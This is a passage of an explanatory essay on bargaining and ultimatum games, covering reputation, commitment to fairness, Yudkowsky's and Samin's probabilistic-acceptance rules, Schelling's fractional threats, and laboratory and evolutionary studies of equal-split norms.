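A responder may also refuse a good offer to get better offers later. Suppose a weak responder, with a war payoff of 25, refuses an offer of 40 and so gives up 15. Ten other proposers are waiting, and each would offer 25 to a weak responder but 45 to one it thought was strong. If the refusal convinces just one of them that the responder is strong, the responder gains 20, which is more than it gave up.

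Fearon suggests that a small nation may fight a war it expects to lose in order to show that it is hard to subdue. This may be why the Finns fought the Soviet Union and the Chechens fought Russia. Some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam in a similar way.

Refusing an offer to build a reputation works only if the proposers don't know the responder's war payoff. If all ten knew it was 25, they would learn nothing from a refusal. The last proposer would offer 25, and the responder would accept because there would be no later proposers to influence. The ninth could foresee this and would also offer 25, and so on back to the first.

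A responder may also refuse for fear that the same proposer will come back for more. Thucydides has Pericles warn the Athenians that if they give in, they will immediately face a greater demand, and Schelling had a similar fear about diplomatic confrontations. The model in which Fey and colleagues let the proposer withdraw an accepted offer shows why this need not happen. When the proposer gambles on a low offer, it already offers the least that the weaker kind of responder would take. Acceptance confirms that the responder is weak, but the proposer gains nothing more from knowing it. This holds only while the balance of power stays the same, so it would not have helped the Finns.

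In a single anonymous encounter, a responder cannot build a reputation, because no later proposer will know what it did. If there is also no hidden strength and there are no future years, the case is the same as the original example, in which the responder loses 5 by refusing 30.

If the responder refuses anyway, the explanation must be a preference or a commitment. A commitment can benefit the responder even in a single encounter. While a reputation improves the offers of later proposers, who hear about a refusal after it has happened, a commitment can improve the present proposer's offer if that proposer can predict the refusal before making the offer.

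### Telling the causes apart

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on future AI systems with general abilities, Clifton sorts costly conflicts by what would prevent them. Disclosure would prevent those that arise from hidden information, and binding promises would prevent those in which one side cannot trust the other to keep a deal. Clifton thinks AI systems of this kind might be better at both than people are, for instance by letting a rival inspect copies of them. Neither ability would be enough when two sides have bound themselves to incompatible demands, each without knowing what the other had done.

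The same approach works for a single refusal. If a responder has just turned down 40, we can ask what would get it to accept a deal.

| Reason for refusing 40 | What would change the answer |
|---|---|
| Hidden strength | An offer just above its true war payoff, here 46, even though the proposer keeps most of the gain |
| Growing weaker | An enforceable guarantee of 40 in the later years too, or the news that there will be no later years |
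| Reputation | Knowing that no later proposer will ever find out |
| Commitment to fairness | An offer that meets its standard |

Hidden strength is the easiest of these reasons to confuse with fairness, because some fairness standards also entitle a stronger responder to more. If the responder's true probability of winning is 0.6, equal gains gives it 60. An offer of 40 is then both worse than war and unfair, so refusing it reveals little about the responder's reasons. The response to an offer of 50 would reveal more, because a strong responder that cares only about its payoff would accept it over the 45 it expects from war, while one committed to equal gains would still refuse.

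A proposer that thinks responders care only about their payoffs will take the refusal of 40 as proof of a strong army, even when the responder is weak and holding out for an equal share. In practice, leaders may not infer military strength from a refusal at all. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders took an opponent's firmness during a crisis as a sign that their own side was less likely to win. They very often took it as a sign that the opponent was willing to fight.

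## How a commitment to fairness protects against exploitation

In the running example, a responder committed to equal shares gives up 15 whenever it refuses an offer of 40. It can recover that loss only if proposers who know about the commitment offer more than they otherwise would.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a rule for deciding what to refuse. His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player can read the other's program, so they can settle all their moves beforehand.

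| Course of play | You | The other player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate in all four rounds | 12 | 12 |
| You always cooperate, the other defects once | 9 | 14 |
| Both defect in all four rounds | 8 | 8 |

Yudkowsky considers 12 each to be fair. Suppose the other player will agree only to a bargain that gives you 9 and them 14. Accepting would give you 9 instead of the 8 you get with no deal. But anyone who can see that your program would accept has no reason to offer you more, so you would get 9 when you might have had 12. If your program refuses, the other player has to choose between 12 from the fair bargain and 8 from no deal.

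An agent is exploitable, relative to some fair outcome, if it accepts a result in which it does worse than that outcome while the other side does better. Yudkowsky's rule is to do worse than the fair outcome only if the other side does too. Defecting throughout satisfies the rule because both players then get less than the fair payoff of 12. A bargain worth 10 to you and 11 to the other player would also satisfy it, so the rule leaves some room for concessions. If bargaining fails, the same rule applies with the no-deal outcome in place of the fair one. An agent that follows it never gives in to blackmail, since that would make the agent worse off, and the blackmailer better off, than if they had no dealings.

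In an ultimatum game over a fixed prize, whatever the responder loses the proposer gains, so accepting an offer below the fair share breaks the rule. If the fair share is 50, going to war follows the rule because it gives the responder 25 and the proposer 45, both less than 50. The simplest way to follow the rule is the threshold policy, which is to accept every offer at or above the fair share and refuse every offer below it.

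Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition of the fair share, without saying how to find it, and asks what an agent should do once it has one. A responder committed to equal shares will therefore refuse 40 even from a proposer who sincerely believes in equal gains. If the responder accepted offers based on any idea of fairness, proposers would have a reason to adopt, or pretend to hold, whichever idea favored them. This is the main reason for refusing an offer that looks fair, and it is hard on honest proposers because the responder treats them exactly as it treats the pretenders.

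### Three premises

The argument for the threshold policy assumes that the proposer can predict how the responder will answer each offer and then makes the offer that leaves it best off. It also assumes that a responder who will accept anything better than war therefore gets the lowest offers. If so, a responder known to refuse offers below 50 gets 50, and a compliant one gets 25.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls coming up with the idea of commitment as a graduate student, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he saw it in practice.

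A commitment works only if the other side knows about it, so most of the examples in Schelling's 1956 essay are constraints that the other side can check. Union leaders who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members so firmly that the company can afford $2 that the leaders would lose their posts if they settled for much less. American negotiators can hold firm on a point fixed by statute if Congress will not meet in time to change it. A private resolve to be treated fairly is much harder to check. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves.

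A commitment that the proposer can't see may even harm the responder. *Strategic delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) reports ultimatum experiments in which players could send delegates to bargain for them. Unobserved delegation by the responder reduced her share, because proposers expected her delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. The assumption that the proposer can predict the responder is therefore safest in Yudkowsky's setting, where agents can read each other's programs.

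A proposer may also foresee a refusal and make the low offer anyway, either because it has bound itself too or because it wouldn't lose much from the refusal. Yudkowsky warns that refusing to sell someone more than half the paperclips they want won't discipline them if they can get the other half next door. In the running example, war leaves the proposer only 5 worse off than an equal split, so even a mild dislike of being dictated to could outweigh the incentive to offer 50. In the laboratory game, the proposer would lose its entire half.

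Some evidence suggests that proposers adapt to responders' commitments. Chen, Wang and Zong (2023), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, had responders announce the smallest offer they would accept and choose a penalty for accepting less. Proposers were more likely to give in, and offered more, when the penalty was large enough to make the commitment fully credible. Yet fewer than 40 per cent of responders chose such a penalty, and the rest left themselves a way to back down even though it weakened their position.

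Compliance attracts low offers only from proposers who want as much as they can get. A proposer who believes in equal gains will offer 40 even to a responder that would have accepted 25. Committing to refuse anything below 50 only causes a war with such a proposer, so whether to commit depends on how many proposers of each kind the responder expects to meet.

### The break-even point

Suppose a share *r* of proposers adapt to the responder's policy, and the rest always offer 40. The responder cannot tell the two groups apart, so it must choose one policy for both.

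| | Proposer that adapts | Proposer that always offers 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Responder committed to 50 | 50 | 25 (war) |
| Compliant responder | 25 | 40 |

On average, the commitment is worth 50*r* + 25(1 − *r*), and compliance is worth 25*r* + 40(1 − *r*). The commitment is worth more when 40*r* exceeds 15, or when *r* is above 3/8.

The same comparison works for any threshold *t* that adapting proposers would meet and any lower fixed offer *f* above the war payoff of 25. Commitment pays if

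*r*(*t* − 25) > (1 − *r*)(*f* − 25)

The left side is what the responder gains from proposers who adapt, and the right side is what it loses by fighting the others. If the others always offer 30, a threshold of 50 benefits the responder once *r* exceeds 1/6. If they always offer 49, *r* has to exceed 24/49, or nearly half. The responder therefore loses the most by fighting proposers who almost meet its threshold. This is a drawback of a strict threshold, because those proposers are the least likely to be exploiting anyone.

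A responder could also commit to 40, the equal-gains share. In the original example, this responder would get 40 from every proposer and never fight. A commitment to 50 is worth more only if *r* exceeds 3/5. When *r* is between 3/8 and 3/5, committing to 50 is better than having no standard but worse than committing to 40, the standard that the stubborn proposers already hold.

The calculation counts only the responder's payoff. When *r* is 3/8, the responder does equally well with either policy, but under the threshold policy five in eight encounters end in war, and each war destroys 30. Konrad and Morath (2016) found a similar loss in an evolutionary model of take-it-or-leave-it bargaining, where the surviving responders reject some offers that are better than their outside option. Proposers may offer more as a result, but the two sides reach agreement less often.

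### Why not demand nearly everything?

Nothing in the argument so far favours fairness, since a proposer that adapts would give in just as readily to a demand for 54.

Yudkowsky gives an extreme case in his later piece on the ultimatum game. The players split $10 in whole dollars, and the proposer makes the offer that will earn it the most, given how the responder will react. An updateless responder chooses the policy that will earn it the most, which is to refuse anything less than $9. The proposer simulates the responder's answer to each possible offer, sees that it would refuse $8 or less, and offers $9. The responder has exploited the proposer using the same reasoning that was supposed to protect responders from exploitation.

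This works because the proposer treats the responder's policy as fixed. A proposer that also reasons about policies will ask why the responder adopted this one, and will see that it did so because proposers give in to it. If this proposer would not give in, the responder would have had no reason to adopt the policy. Yudkowsky says such a proposer must not offer $9 because it sees the responder rewrite itself to accept only $9, since otherwise the responder will rewrite itself that way.

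The proposer could offer $5 and let the greedy responder refuse, or offer $9 with a probability of at most 55 per cent. The second option gives the responder an expected $4.95 at most, slightly less than the $5 it would have got by asking for half. Yudkowsky applies this only to demands that somebody designed. A farmer should still harvest a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain, because nobody chose the yield to influence him.

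In the running example, a proposer who refuses to give the responder 54 loses only 1, exchanging 46 for an expected 45, while the responder gets 25 instead of 54. If a fraction *r* of proposers adapt and the rest never offer more than 50, a responder committed to 54 averages 54*r* + 25(1 − *r*). Because the responder risks 25 to gain 4, this is better than the 50 it could have had from everyone only if *r* exceeds 25/29, about 86 per cent.

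But this defence works only if there is a share that proposers will offer but not exceed. Yudkowsky's proposer resists $9 because it regards $5 as fair, but a proposer that regarded $3 as fair could use the same argument to resist $5. Two agents that both reason about policies can each try to commit first, and Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had derived a formal solution to this "precommitment warfare". He claimed only that once most agents share an idea of the fair split, none of them gains by claiming to deserve more.

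Schelling's essay shows what happens when fairness plays no part. He imagines a society in which everyone regards the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If both bargainers know each other's limits, the first to make a firm offer wins and the other takes what is left, however little. Schelling also notes that a bargainer who makes a large demand may bind itself to more than the other side can concede. If the proposer's war payoff turned out to be 48 instead of 45, a commitment to 54 would cause a war, but a commitment to 50 would not.

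Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, formalizes Schelling's idea. In the model, a side can commit because it would lose something by conceding, and the size of that loss depends on both sides' demands. As the loss becomes very large, the model predicts a single division, Kalai's proportional solution (distinct from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution), which keeps the sides' gains over disagreement in a fixed ratio. So when both sides can commit, the contest need not end with one of them taking nearly everything.

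### Greed in a population

*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) gives a different, evolutionary answer to the greedy responder. It models a population whose members meet in pairs to divide a prize. "Obstinate" agents demand a fixed share from everyone. "Sophisticated" agents recognize what the other will demand and take the rest. When the size of the prize is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the outcome is an equal split.

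Suppose a share *q* of the population adapts and everyone else insists on exactly half. An agent that demands 90 per cent gets it from the adapters and nothing from the others, so it averages 0.9*q*. An agent that demands half always gets half. The greedy agent therefore averages more only if *q* is above 5/9, and even one that demands the whole prize needs *q* above 1/2. As long as more than half the population insists on half, no greedier demand can spread.

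Adapters therefore benefit when other people insist on half. While the norm holds, they do just as well as those who insist, so nothing stops their numbers from growing. In an earlier version of the paper, Ellingsen (1995) remarks that "flexibility attracts greediness" in noisy environments, where flexible behaviour survives and some bargains fail.

Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, simulated a similar population of 100 agents. The agents copied successful strategies and, one time in a hundred, switched to a random strategy. When the only strategies were fixed demands, almost all the agents soon demanded half and kept doing so. Adding the adaptive strategy made this norm much less stable.

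By about period 20,000 in one run of 50,000 periods, adapters had replaced many of the agents who insisted on half. Around period 23,000, random changes produced a few agents who demanded everything. These greedy agents prospered by exploiting the many adapters, and others copied them. The adapters then disappeared, so nobody was left to accept the greedy agents' demands. Disagreements were frequent for nearly 10,000 periods before the equal split returned.

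How much this matters depends on how the agents learn. In the settings Dawid and Dermietzel tried, the average demand differed from an equal split by 7 per cent to more than 40 per cent of the fair share. The deviations were usually smaller when agents could compare themselves with more of the population. Still, the simulations suggest that a commitment to fairness is partly a public service, because each responder that gives way makes greedy demands a little more profitable, which harms everyone else.

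### Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) tested how far people use the power to commit. Pairs of students divided 12 euros in whole-euro amounts. If the responder refused, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

The experiment had three versions. In the first, the ordinary ultimatum game, the responder chose the smallest offer it would accept, but the proposer did not see this minimum. In the second, the proposer saw the minimum before making an offer, and the responder could not lower it afterwards. In the third, both sides committed to a minimum at the same time and then saw each other's. The experimenters recruited 288 students in Jena, 96 for each version. Everyone kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new opponent in each.

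If everyone cares only about money and only the responder can commit, the responder should insist on 10 euros. That leaves the proposer with 2, the same amount it would get from a refusal. The responder would then have as much power as the proposer has in the ordinary game.

Responders used their commitments, but demanded far less than they could have. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate that responders in the two commitment games insisted on 6.4 euros on average. No responder insisted on 10, although seven proposers asked for 10 or more for themselves, 39 times in all. When the proposer could not see the responder's minimum, experienced responders set it at only about 4 euros. People demanded more when the demand could influence the offer, which supports Schelling's point about visibility.

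When only responders could commit, they also earned about 2.3 euros more by the last round than responders in the ordinary game, yet proposers did not earn significantly less. This was possible because agreement had become 21 percentage points more likely. Each extra agreement adds 10 euros to a pair's joint earnings, so the extra agreements were worth about 2.1 euros per pair, nearly all of the responders' gain. Agreement became more likely because proposers could see the responder's commitment. In the ordinary game, they had to guess what the responder would accept and often guessed too low.

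This result is better than the exploitation argument predicts. In theory, every game ends in agreement with or without commitment, so commitment only moves money from the proposer to the responder. In the experiment, commitment mostly saved money that the pair would otherwise have lost. But this result emerged as participants gained practice, using a device that made every commitment visible and impossible to revoke.

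Responders most often committed to 6 euros, an equal share of the total. Splitting the gains over the no-deal outcome equally would have given the responder 5 euros and the proposer 7, so responders tended to choose the standard that was simpler and better for them. When both sides could commit, nearly all commitments by experienced players were for 5 or 6 euros. Proposers made such commitments too, although they could do at least as well by waiting to see the responder's figure.

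A preference for equality alone doesn't explain why responders limited their demands, because proposers in the ordinary game had almost the same opportunity and became greedier with experience. Chlaß and Miettinen suggest that people care about how much freedom a commitment leaves the other side, or that they return unkindness. In their model of the second idea, a responder's commitment to more than half makes the proposer spiteful. For example, a spiteful proposer might count each euro the responder gets as a loss of two-thirds of a euro to itself. If the responder insists on 7, accepting gives the proposer 5 euros but is worth only a third of a euro to it, so it would rather refuse and keep its 2. A commitment to 6 provokes no spite, and the proposer accepts. The model fits the behaviour but doesn't prove that spite caused it. If the model is right, a responder that demands nearly everything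 will fail even against proposers that have made no commitment of their own.

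## Refusing unfair offers only some of the time

A responder that refuses every offer below 50 treats an offer of 49 the same as an offer of 26. Yudkowsky regards this as the flaw in the threshold policy. If two agents divide $10, and one thinks the fair share is $5 while the other thinks it is $4.99, a strict threshold can leave both with nothing. In the running example, that one-cent disagreement would lead to war. Honest parties often disagree by much more than a cent, so strict thresholds would cause many wars that nobody tried to provoke.

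A little leniency doesn't solve the problem. If the responder accepts anything within a dollar of the fair share, a proposer who can predict this will offer $4, and $4 has become the new threshold. Yudkowsky's informal suggestion is to leave the answer partly to chance. The responder accepts every offer at or above what it considers fair. It accepts a lower offer with a probability that leaves the proposer slightly worse off, on average, than a fair offer would. When the fair share of $10 is $5, his formula for accepting a lower offer of *q* dollars is

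*p* = [5 / (10 − *q*)]^1.01

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

The extra hundredth in the exponent gives the proposer a reason to be fair, because with an exponent of exactly 1, it would average $5 from any offer up to $5. The responder's average falls much faster than the proposer's, but Yudkowsky aims only to ensure that the proposer gains nothing by offering less, not to make the two averages equal.

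In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin (2024) recommends the same procedure for ultimatums and threats in general. You work out the fair division and try to agree on it. If the other side insists on something else, you give in with a probability just low enough that they don't gain by insisting. Samin takes the idea from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky in which children learn it by dividing sweets. A child whose offer is refused knows that the other child isn't punishing anyone, since both are following a rule they learned together.

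Other probabilities would also protect the responder. One of Samin's readers proposed accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer, so that the responder accepts $4 out of $10 with 40 per cent probability. The proposer still does best by offering half. But as Samin replied, the responder turns down far more money than it needs to, because it could safely accept the $4 with 83 per cent probability.

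### The general rule

The same reasoning works when refusal means war. Let *F* be what the proposer would get from a fair division, *K* what it would keep if the responder accepted its actual offer, and *W* its war payoff. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer averages

*pK* + (1 − *p*)*W*

The unfair offer doesn't pay if this average is less than *F*, which means that

*p* < (*F* − *W*) / (*K* − *W*)

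In the laboratory game *W* is zero, so for an offer of $4 the limit is 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

Samin applies the procedure to the game of Chicken. In a crash, each driver loses 100. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, they get nothing. Samin takes a fair payoff to be 2 each, which the drivers can average by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If the other driver has committed to going straight, the limit on your chance of swerving is (2 + 100) / (5 + 100), or 102/105, so you swerve about 97 per cent of the time. The other driver then averages a little less than 2 and would have done better to toss the coin. You lose about 4 on average, compared with 1 if you always swerved and 100 if you never did.

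The running example is less encouraging. If the fair share is 50 and the proposer offers 40, the proposer would get 60 if the responder accepts, compared with 50 from a fair deal and 45 from war. The responder must therefore accept less than 5/15, or one third, of the time, so the offer leads to war more than two-thirds of the time.

| Offer | Highest safe chance of acceptance | Chance of war | Responder's average | Under a strict threshold |
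|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 5/6 | 17% | 45 | 25 |
| 45 | 1/2 | 50% | 35 | 25 |
| 40 | 1/3 | 67% | 30 | 25 |
| 30 | 1/5 | 80% | 26 | 25 |

Probabilistic acceptance helps most when the offer is just below the threshold. With an offer of 49, the responder loses 24 under a strict threshold but only 4 under probabilistic acceptance. With an offer of 30, the two policies give almost the same result.

War is so frequent here because the proposer loses little from it. At the limit, the chance of war multiplied by the proposer's loss from war equals *K* − *F*, the amount by which the proposer overreached. A proposer who offers 40 has overreached by 10. War leaves it 15 worse off than getting its way, so the chance of war must be two-thirds for it to lose 10 on average. If each side lost 45 from war instead of 15, the proposer's war payoff would be 15, the limit would rise to 35/45, or 7/9, and war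 would follow two times in nine. The rule therefore makes war rare only when the proposer would lose a lot from it, as in Chicken.

The formula doesn't include the responder's war payoff. Suppose the proposer has the weapon described earlier, which lowers that payoff from 25 to 5. The responder must still refuse an offer of 40 two times in three to make it unprofitable for the proposer, but the responder's average payoff falls from 30 to less than 17. A responder with that much to lose may reasonably decide not to try to deter such offers.

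Probabilistic acceptance makes a fairness commitment worthwhile in more situations. Suppose again that a share *r* of proposers adapt to the responder's policy and the rest always offer 40. A strict commitment to 50 is better than compliance only if *r* exceeds 3/8. With probabilistic acceptance, the responder averages 30 against the stubborn proposers instead of 25, so its policy is worth 50*r* + 30(1 − *r*), compared with 25*r* + 40(1 − *r*) for compliance. The break-even share falls to 2/7. If the stubborn proposers offer 49, the break-even share is nearly a half with a strict commitment but only 4/29, or about 14 per cent, with probabilistic acceptance.

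Compared with a commitment to 40, which never leads to war, the break-even share falls from 3/5 to 1/2.

### Schelling's fractional threat

In 2013 Yudkowsky asked his readers whether anyone had already published the principle of accepting unfair bargains only when both sides do worse than they would under a fair one. Someone had suggested Schelling to him without naming a chapter. The arithmetic of the probabilistic version, at least, is in chapter 7 of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*.

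Schelling imagines one side threatening that, unless the other complies, it will do something that hurts both. The other side gets 0 if it complies, 1 if it defies the threat and nothing happens, and −*X* if the threat is carried out. The threat is effective only if the threatener carries it out with a probability above 1/(1 + *X*). This is the same as the rule above for refusal, with 1 corresponding to *K* − *F*, what the proposer hopes to gain, and 1 + *X* to *K* − *W*.

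Schelling's reason for scaling down a threat is that threats sometimes fail. The other side may not have heard the threat, may have bound itself already, or may have preferences that nobody expected. Suppose there is a probability *P* of such a failure, however large the threat. The threatener gets 1 if the other side complies, 0 if it defies the threat and nothing happens, and −*Y* if the threat has to be carried out. A threat carried out with probability π is then worth

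1 − *P* − *P*π*Y*

to the threatener, so the best π is the lowest one that works. If *P* is 0.2, *X* is 4 and *Y* is 9, a threat of certain punishment is worth −1, and the threatener would do better to keep quiet. A threat of punishment one time in five is worth 0.44.

Schelling readily called this a threat. Some people who now recommend the rule also advise never giving in to threats, and *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game* (2026) asks how they can hold both views. One commenter replied that probabilistic acceptance at least lacks the spite of a flat refusal. That may be true, but the responder is still using the prospect of mutual harm to get a better offer.

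The formula works for any value of *F*, so it can't determine which value to use. A comment on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* points out that a responder can use the same method to make almost any offer the proposer's best one. A responder who wanted $8 out of $10 could accept $5 slightly less than 40 per cent of the time. The proposer would then average less from offering half than the $2 they would keep by offering $8.

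The proposer can likewise accept an excessive demand only some of the time. In the running example, a proposer who regards 50 as fair could accept a demand for 54 with a probability of up to 25/29, or about 86 per cent, without rewarding it. Either side can therefore use the method to defend a fairness standard, but the method does not determine what that standard should be.

### Other ways to compromise

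Yudkowsky's original proposal in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* was deterministic. Each side prepares a series of bargains, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later bargain is worse for both sides, and the side that prepared the series loses more. If you consider 100 each fair, your series might continue with 98 for you and 99 for the other side, then 96 and 98. The two sides then look for a bargain that appears in both series. If they find none, they get the outcome they would have had without a deal.

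Such a series lets you make concessions without rewarding a self-serving idea of fairness, because each step leaves the other side worse off than if it had agreed with you at the start. But both sides must be able to agree on results that waste something, for example by leaving part of the prize unused.

How much they waste depends on how steeply the series falls. In the running example, suppose the responder starts from 50–50 and the proposer starts from 60 for itself and 40 for the responder. If each concession of 2 also lowers the other side's payoff by 1, as in Yudkowsky's numbers, the two series meet where the proposer gets 40 and the responder 30. The proposer would rather go to war, which is worth 45 to it. If each concession of 10 lowers the other side's payoff by 1, the series meet at about 48.9 for the proposer and 38.9 for the responder, which both prefer to war.

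Stuart Armstrong, responding to the post, took this to its limit. Each side names the division it considers fair, and each receives the share that the other side's division gives it. The responder thinks the proposer should have 50, and the proposer thinks the responder should have 40, so they get 50 and 40 and waste the remaining 10. The proposer's average is the same as when it offers 40 to a responder who accepts a third of the time, but the responder gets 40 instead of 30.

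The two sides can reach the same averages in the single-offer game if both randomize. If the responder accepts 40 a third of the time, and the proposer offers 50 half the time and 40 otherwise, the proposer averages 50 and the responder 40. War then breaks out in a third of encounters rather than two-thirds. Neither side gains from holding to its own standard, because the responder would also get 40 by adopting the proposer's standard, and the proposer would also get 50 by adopting the responder's.

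Armstrong's version leaves out the penalty, and commenters disagreed about whether it should. If the proposer gets 50 whatever it assigns to the responder, it loses nothing by assigning 10 instead of 40. One commenter imagined "pirates", who care first about their own payoff but break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other side. Armstrong's rule doesn't protect the responder against a pirate, but even a tiny penalty for each step away from fairness would make the pirate offer a fair split. Another commenter answered that when a disagreement is sincere, both sides do better without a penalty, and that a side which reliably refuses to give in to blackmail doesn't need one.

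The case for a small penalty seems stronger. In the running example, a penalty of one-tenth leaves each side only 1.1 worse off than under Armstrong's result, and some real opponents probably bear a grudge. Some waste may also be unavoidable. Yudkowsky says he devised his scheme in response to Armstrong's earlier proof that no bargaining solution can capture all the available gains and also give no one a reason to lie about their preferences. Lying about what you think is fair raises a similar problem.

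*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant et al., 2017) formalizes Yudkowsky's idea. Each player has a "fair set", the outcomes in which it doesn't think the others have exploited it. Roughly, each player must have an acceptable response to whatever the others do, and its acceptable responses must not change abruptly when the others' behaviour changes slightly. A standard fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one outcome belongs to every player's fair set. From the outcomes that everyone accepts, the procedure picks one that can't be made better for one player without making it worse for another.

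Their examples use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If each player objects only to earning less than the other, they both cooperate. In a harder case, each thinks that it should cooperate 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each will accept less than 1.1, but for every unit it gives up, it lowers the most it will let the other get, initially 0.8, by a tenth of a unit. In the best outcome acceptable to both, each cooperates with probability 23/30 and gets about 0.77. Because of their self-serving standards, each gets almost a quarter less than it would from full cooperation.

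"Fair" here means only "not exploited", and a player may be happy to exploit others. In a third example, one player is satisfied with any outcome in which it cooperates, so the procedure allows the other player to defect every time. Garrabrant and colleagues think the advantage of their approach is that it turns a question for the group into one each player can answer for itself, but they call the question of what a player should count as fair "still wide open".

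### Information, dice and second offers

To use probabilistic acceptance, the responder needs to know how bad war would be for the proposer. Suppose it believes the proposer's war payoff is 45 and accepts an offer of 40 a third of the time. If the true figure is 48, the proposer averages 52 from that offer, more than it would get from a fair one.

A proposer planning to make a low offer therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much war would cost it. If the responder believed that war would cost the proposer 45 instead of 15, the responder would accept an offer of 40 seven times in nine, and the proposer would average almost 57. In bargaining, the incentive is usually to look strong instead.

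Samin advises responders never to give in to a threat if they know nothing about the other side's payoffs, and otherwise to give in only as often as they are certain is safe. In the running example, a responder who is sure only that the proposer's war payoff is no higher than 48 should accept an offer of 40 less than one time in six. If that payoff could be as high as 50, accepting with any probability is unsafe, and the responder should return to the strict threshold.

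The proposer also has to believe that the responder will abide by the dice roll. A responder offered 40 would gain 15 by accepting, so it will be tempted to roll again if the first roll calls for war. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, the head of a risk-analysis team at a financial technology company describes using the rule on an employer. Before the annual performance review, the employee told the boss that the chance of staying would be 100 per cent after the top rating, 90 per cent after an average one, 70 per cent after a below-average one and 50 per cent after being put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

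The boss never saw the roll. The employee had offered to fix the random number in advance and give the boss a coded fingerprint of it, so the boss could check afterwards that nobody had changed it, but the boss thought this unnecessary. A commenter warned that in a workplace less used to probabilities, anyone who negotiated this way would get a reputation for playing nasty games. A state that announced it had rolled a die and must now go to war would surely fare worse. One of Samin's readers asked how to avoid accusations of "gambling with lives", and Samin suggested that a public record of past decisions in similar situations might serve the same purpose as a public roll.

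Another difficulty is that the threat of refusal no longer deters a low opening offer if the proposer can make a second one. Suppose the proposer offers 40 and, if the responder refuses, offers 50 instead of going to war. It then gets 60 a third of the time and 50 otherwise, or more than 53 on average. Even when its first offer is refused, it gets as much as if it had offered 50 from the start.

Samin's answer is to reject every early offer from this kind of proposer, explain the policy, and decide at random whether to accept only when the proposer makes its final offer. But a proposer may have an honest reason to make another offer, such as discovering that its alternatives are worse than it thought. A commenter who raised this case couldn't find a policy that allowed for such changes of mind without also rewarding the tactic. The problem doesn't arise in the single-offer game, where refusal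 leads straight to war, but it would in most real negotiations.

### Responders who give in too easily

The formula assumes that the proposer knows which responder it is facing. If it doesn't, a few compliant responders can make it profitable to offer everyone an unfair split. Yudkowsky gives an example with $10 to divide. If you accept a $3 offer with 70 per cent probability, the proposer averages $4.90 by making it, slightly less than the $5 it could get by being fair. But if some responders are "doves" who accept $3 with 90 per cent probability, the proposer averages $6.30 from them. Once more than 1 in 14 responders is a dove, the proposer averages more than $5 by offering everyone $3.

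The other responders can compensate by refusing more often. If a quarter of responders are doves, the rest have to accept $3 about 65 per cent of the time instead of 70. Yudkowsky's gently sloping formula is therefore suitable only when nearly everyone uses it. In a comment on his 2013 post, he similarly said that the descending series has to be steep enough that a few pushovers don't make a skewed standard profitable.

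Compliant responders limit how well harsher refusals can deter unfair offers. In the running example, a proposer who offers 25 gets 75 from a compliant responder and 45 from a war with anyone else. If more than one responder in six is compliant, the proposer averages more than the 50 a fair offer would bring, even if all the others refuse every unfair offer. No policy of refusal can then make a fair offer the proposer's best choice, unless proposers learn to tell the two kinds of responder apart. In the laboratory game, refusal leaves the proposer with nothing, so noncompliant responders can still deter an offer of $1 as long as no more than five responders in nine would accept it.

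Schelling also noticed that if people differ in how much they mind the consequences, the smallest effective threat is different for each of them, and a more probable punishment deters more of them. He compares burglars who steal for money, and would be put off by a moderate risk of prison, with those who steal for fun. Refusing unfair offers more often would deter more proposers but lead to more wars with the rest, so a responder who doesn't know what kind of proposer it faces has to weigh one effect against the other.

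### Stones, fields and robots

Some counterparts can't be deterred, such as a robot built to refuse anything below $9. Yudkowsky would resist the robot just as he would a calculating opponent, because the robot, unlike the field of grain, has a designer.

Samin at first had a different view of what counts as a threat. If the other player is a stone with "Threat" written on it, you should treat it like any other threat, even though it won't respond to anything you do. People will throw fewer stones at you if you always react to what others do and ignore what is going on inside them. A reader objected that everyone swerves to avoid a boulder rolling down the road. But if you give way to boulders, other agents have an incentive to look like boulders.

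In reply, Samin explained that "stone" meant a player with fixed behaviour and known payoffs. He agreed that you should swerve to avoid a natural boulder, but not one that somebody put there because they expected you to swerve, or an agent that turned itself into one for that reason. Another commenter reached much the same conclusion by arguing that anyone who benefits when you give way is your real opponent, even if they put a rock in your path instead of facing you themselves.

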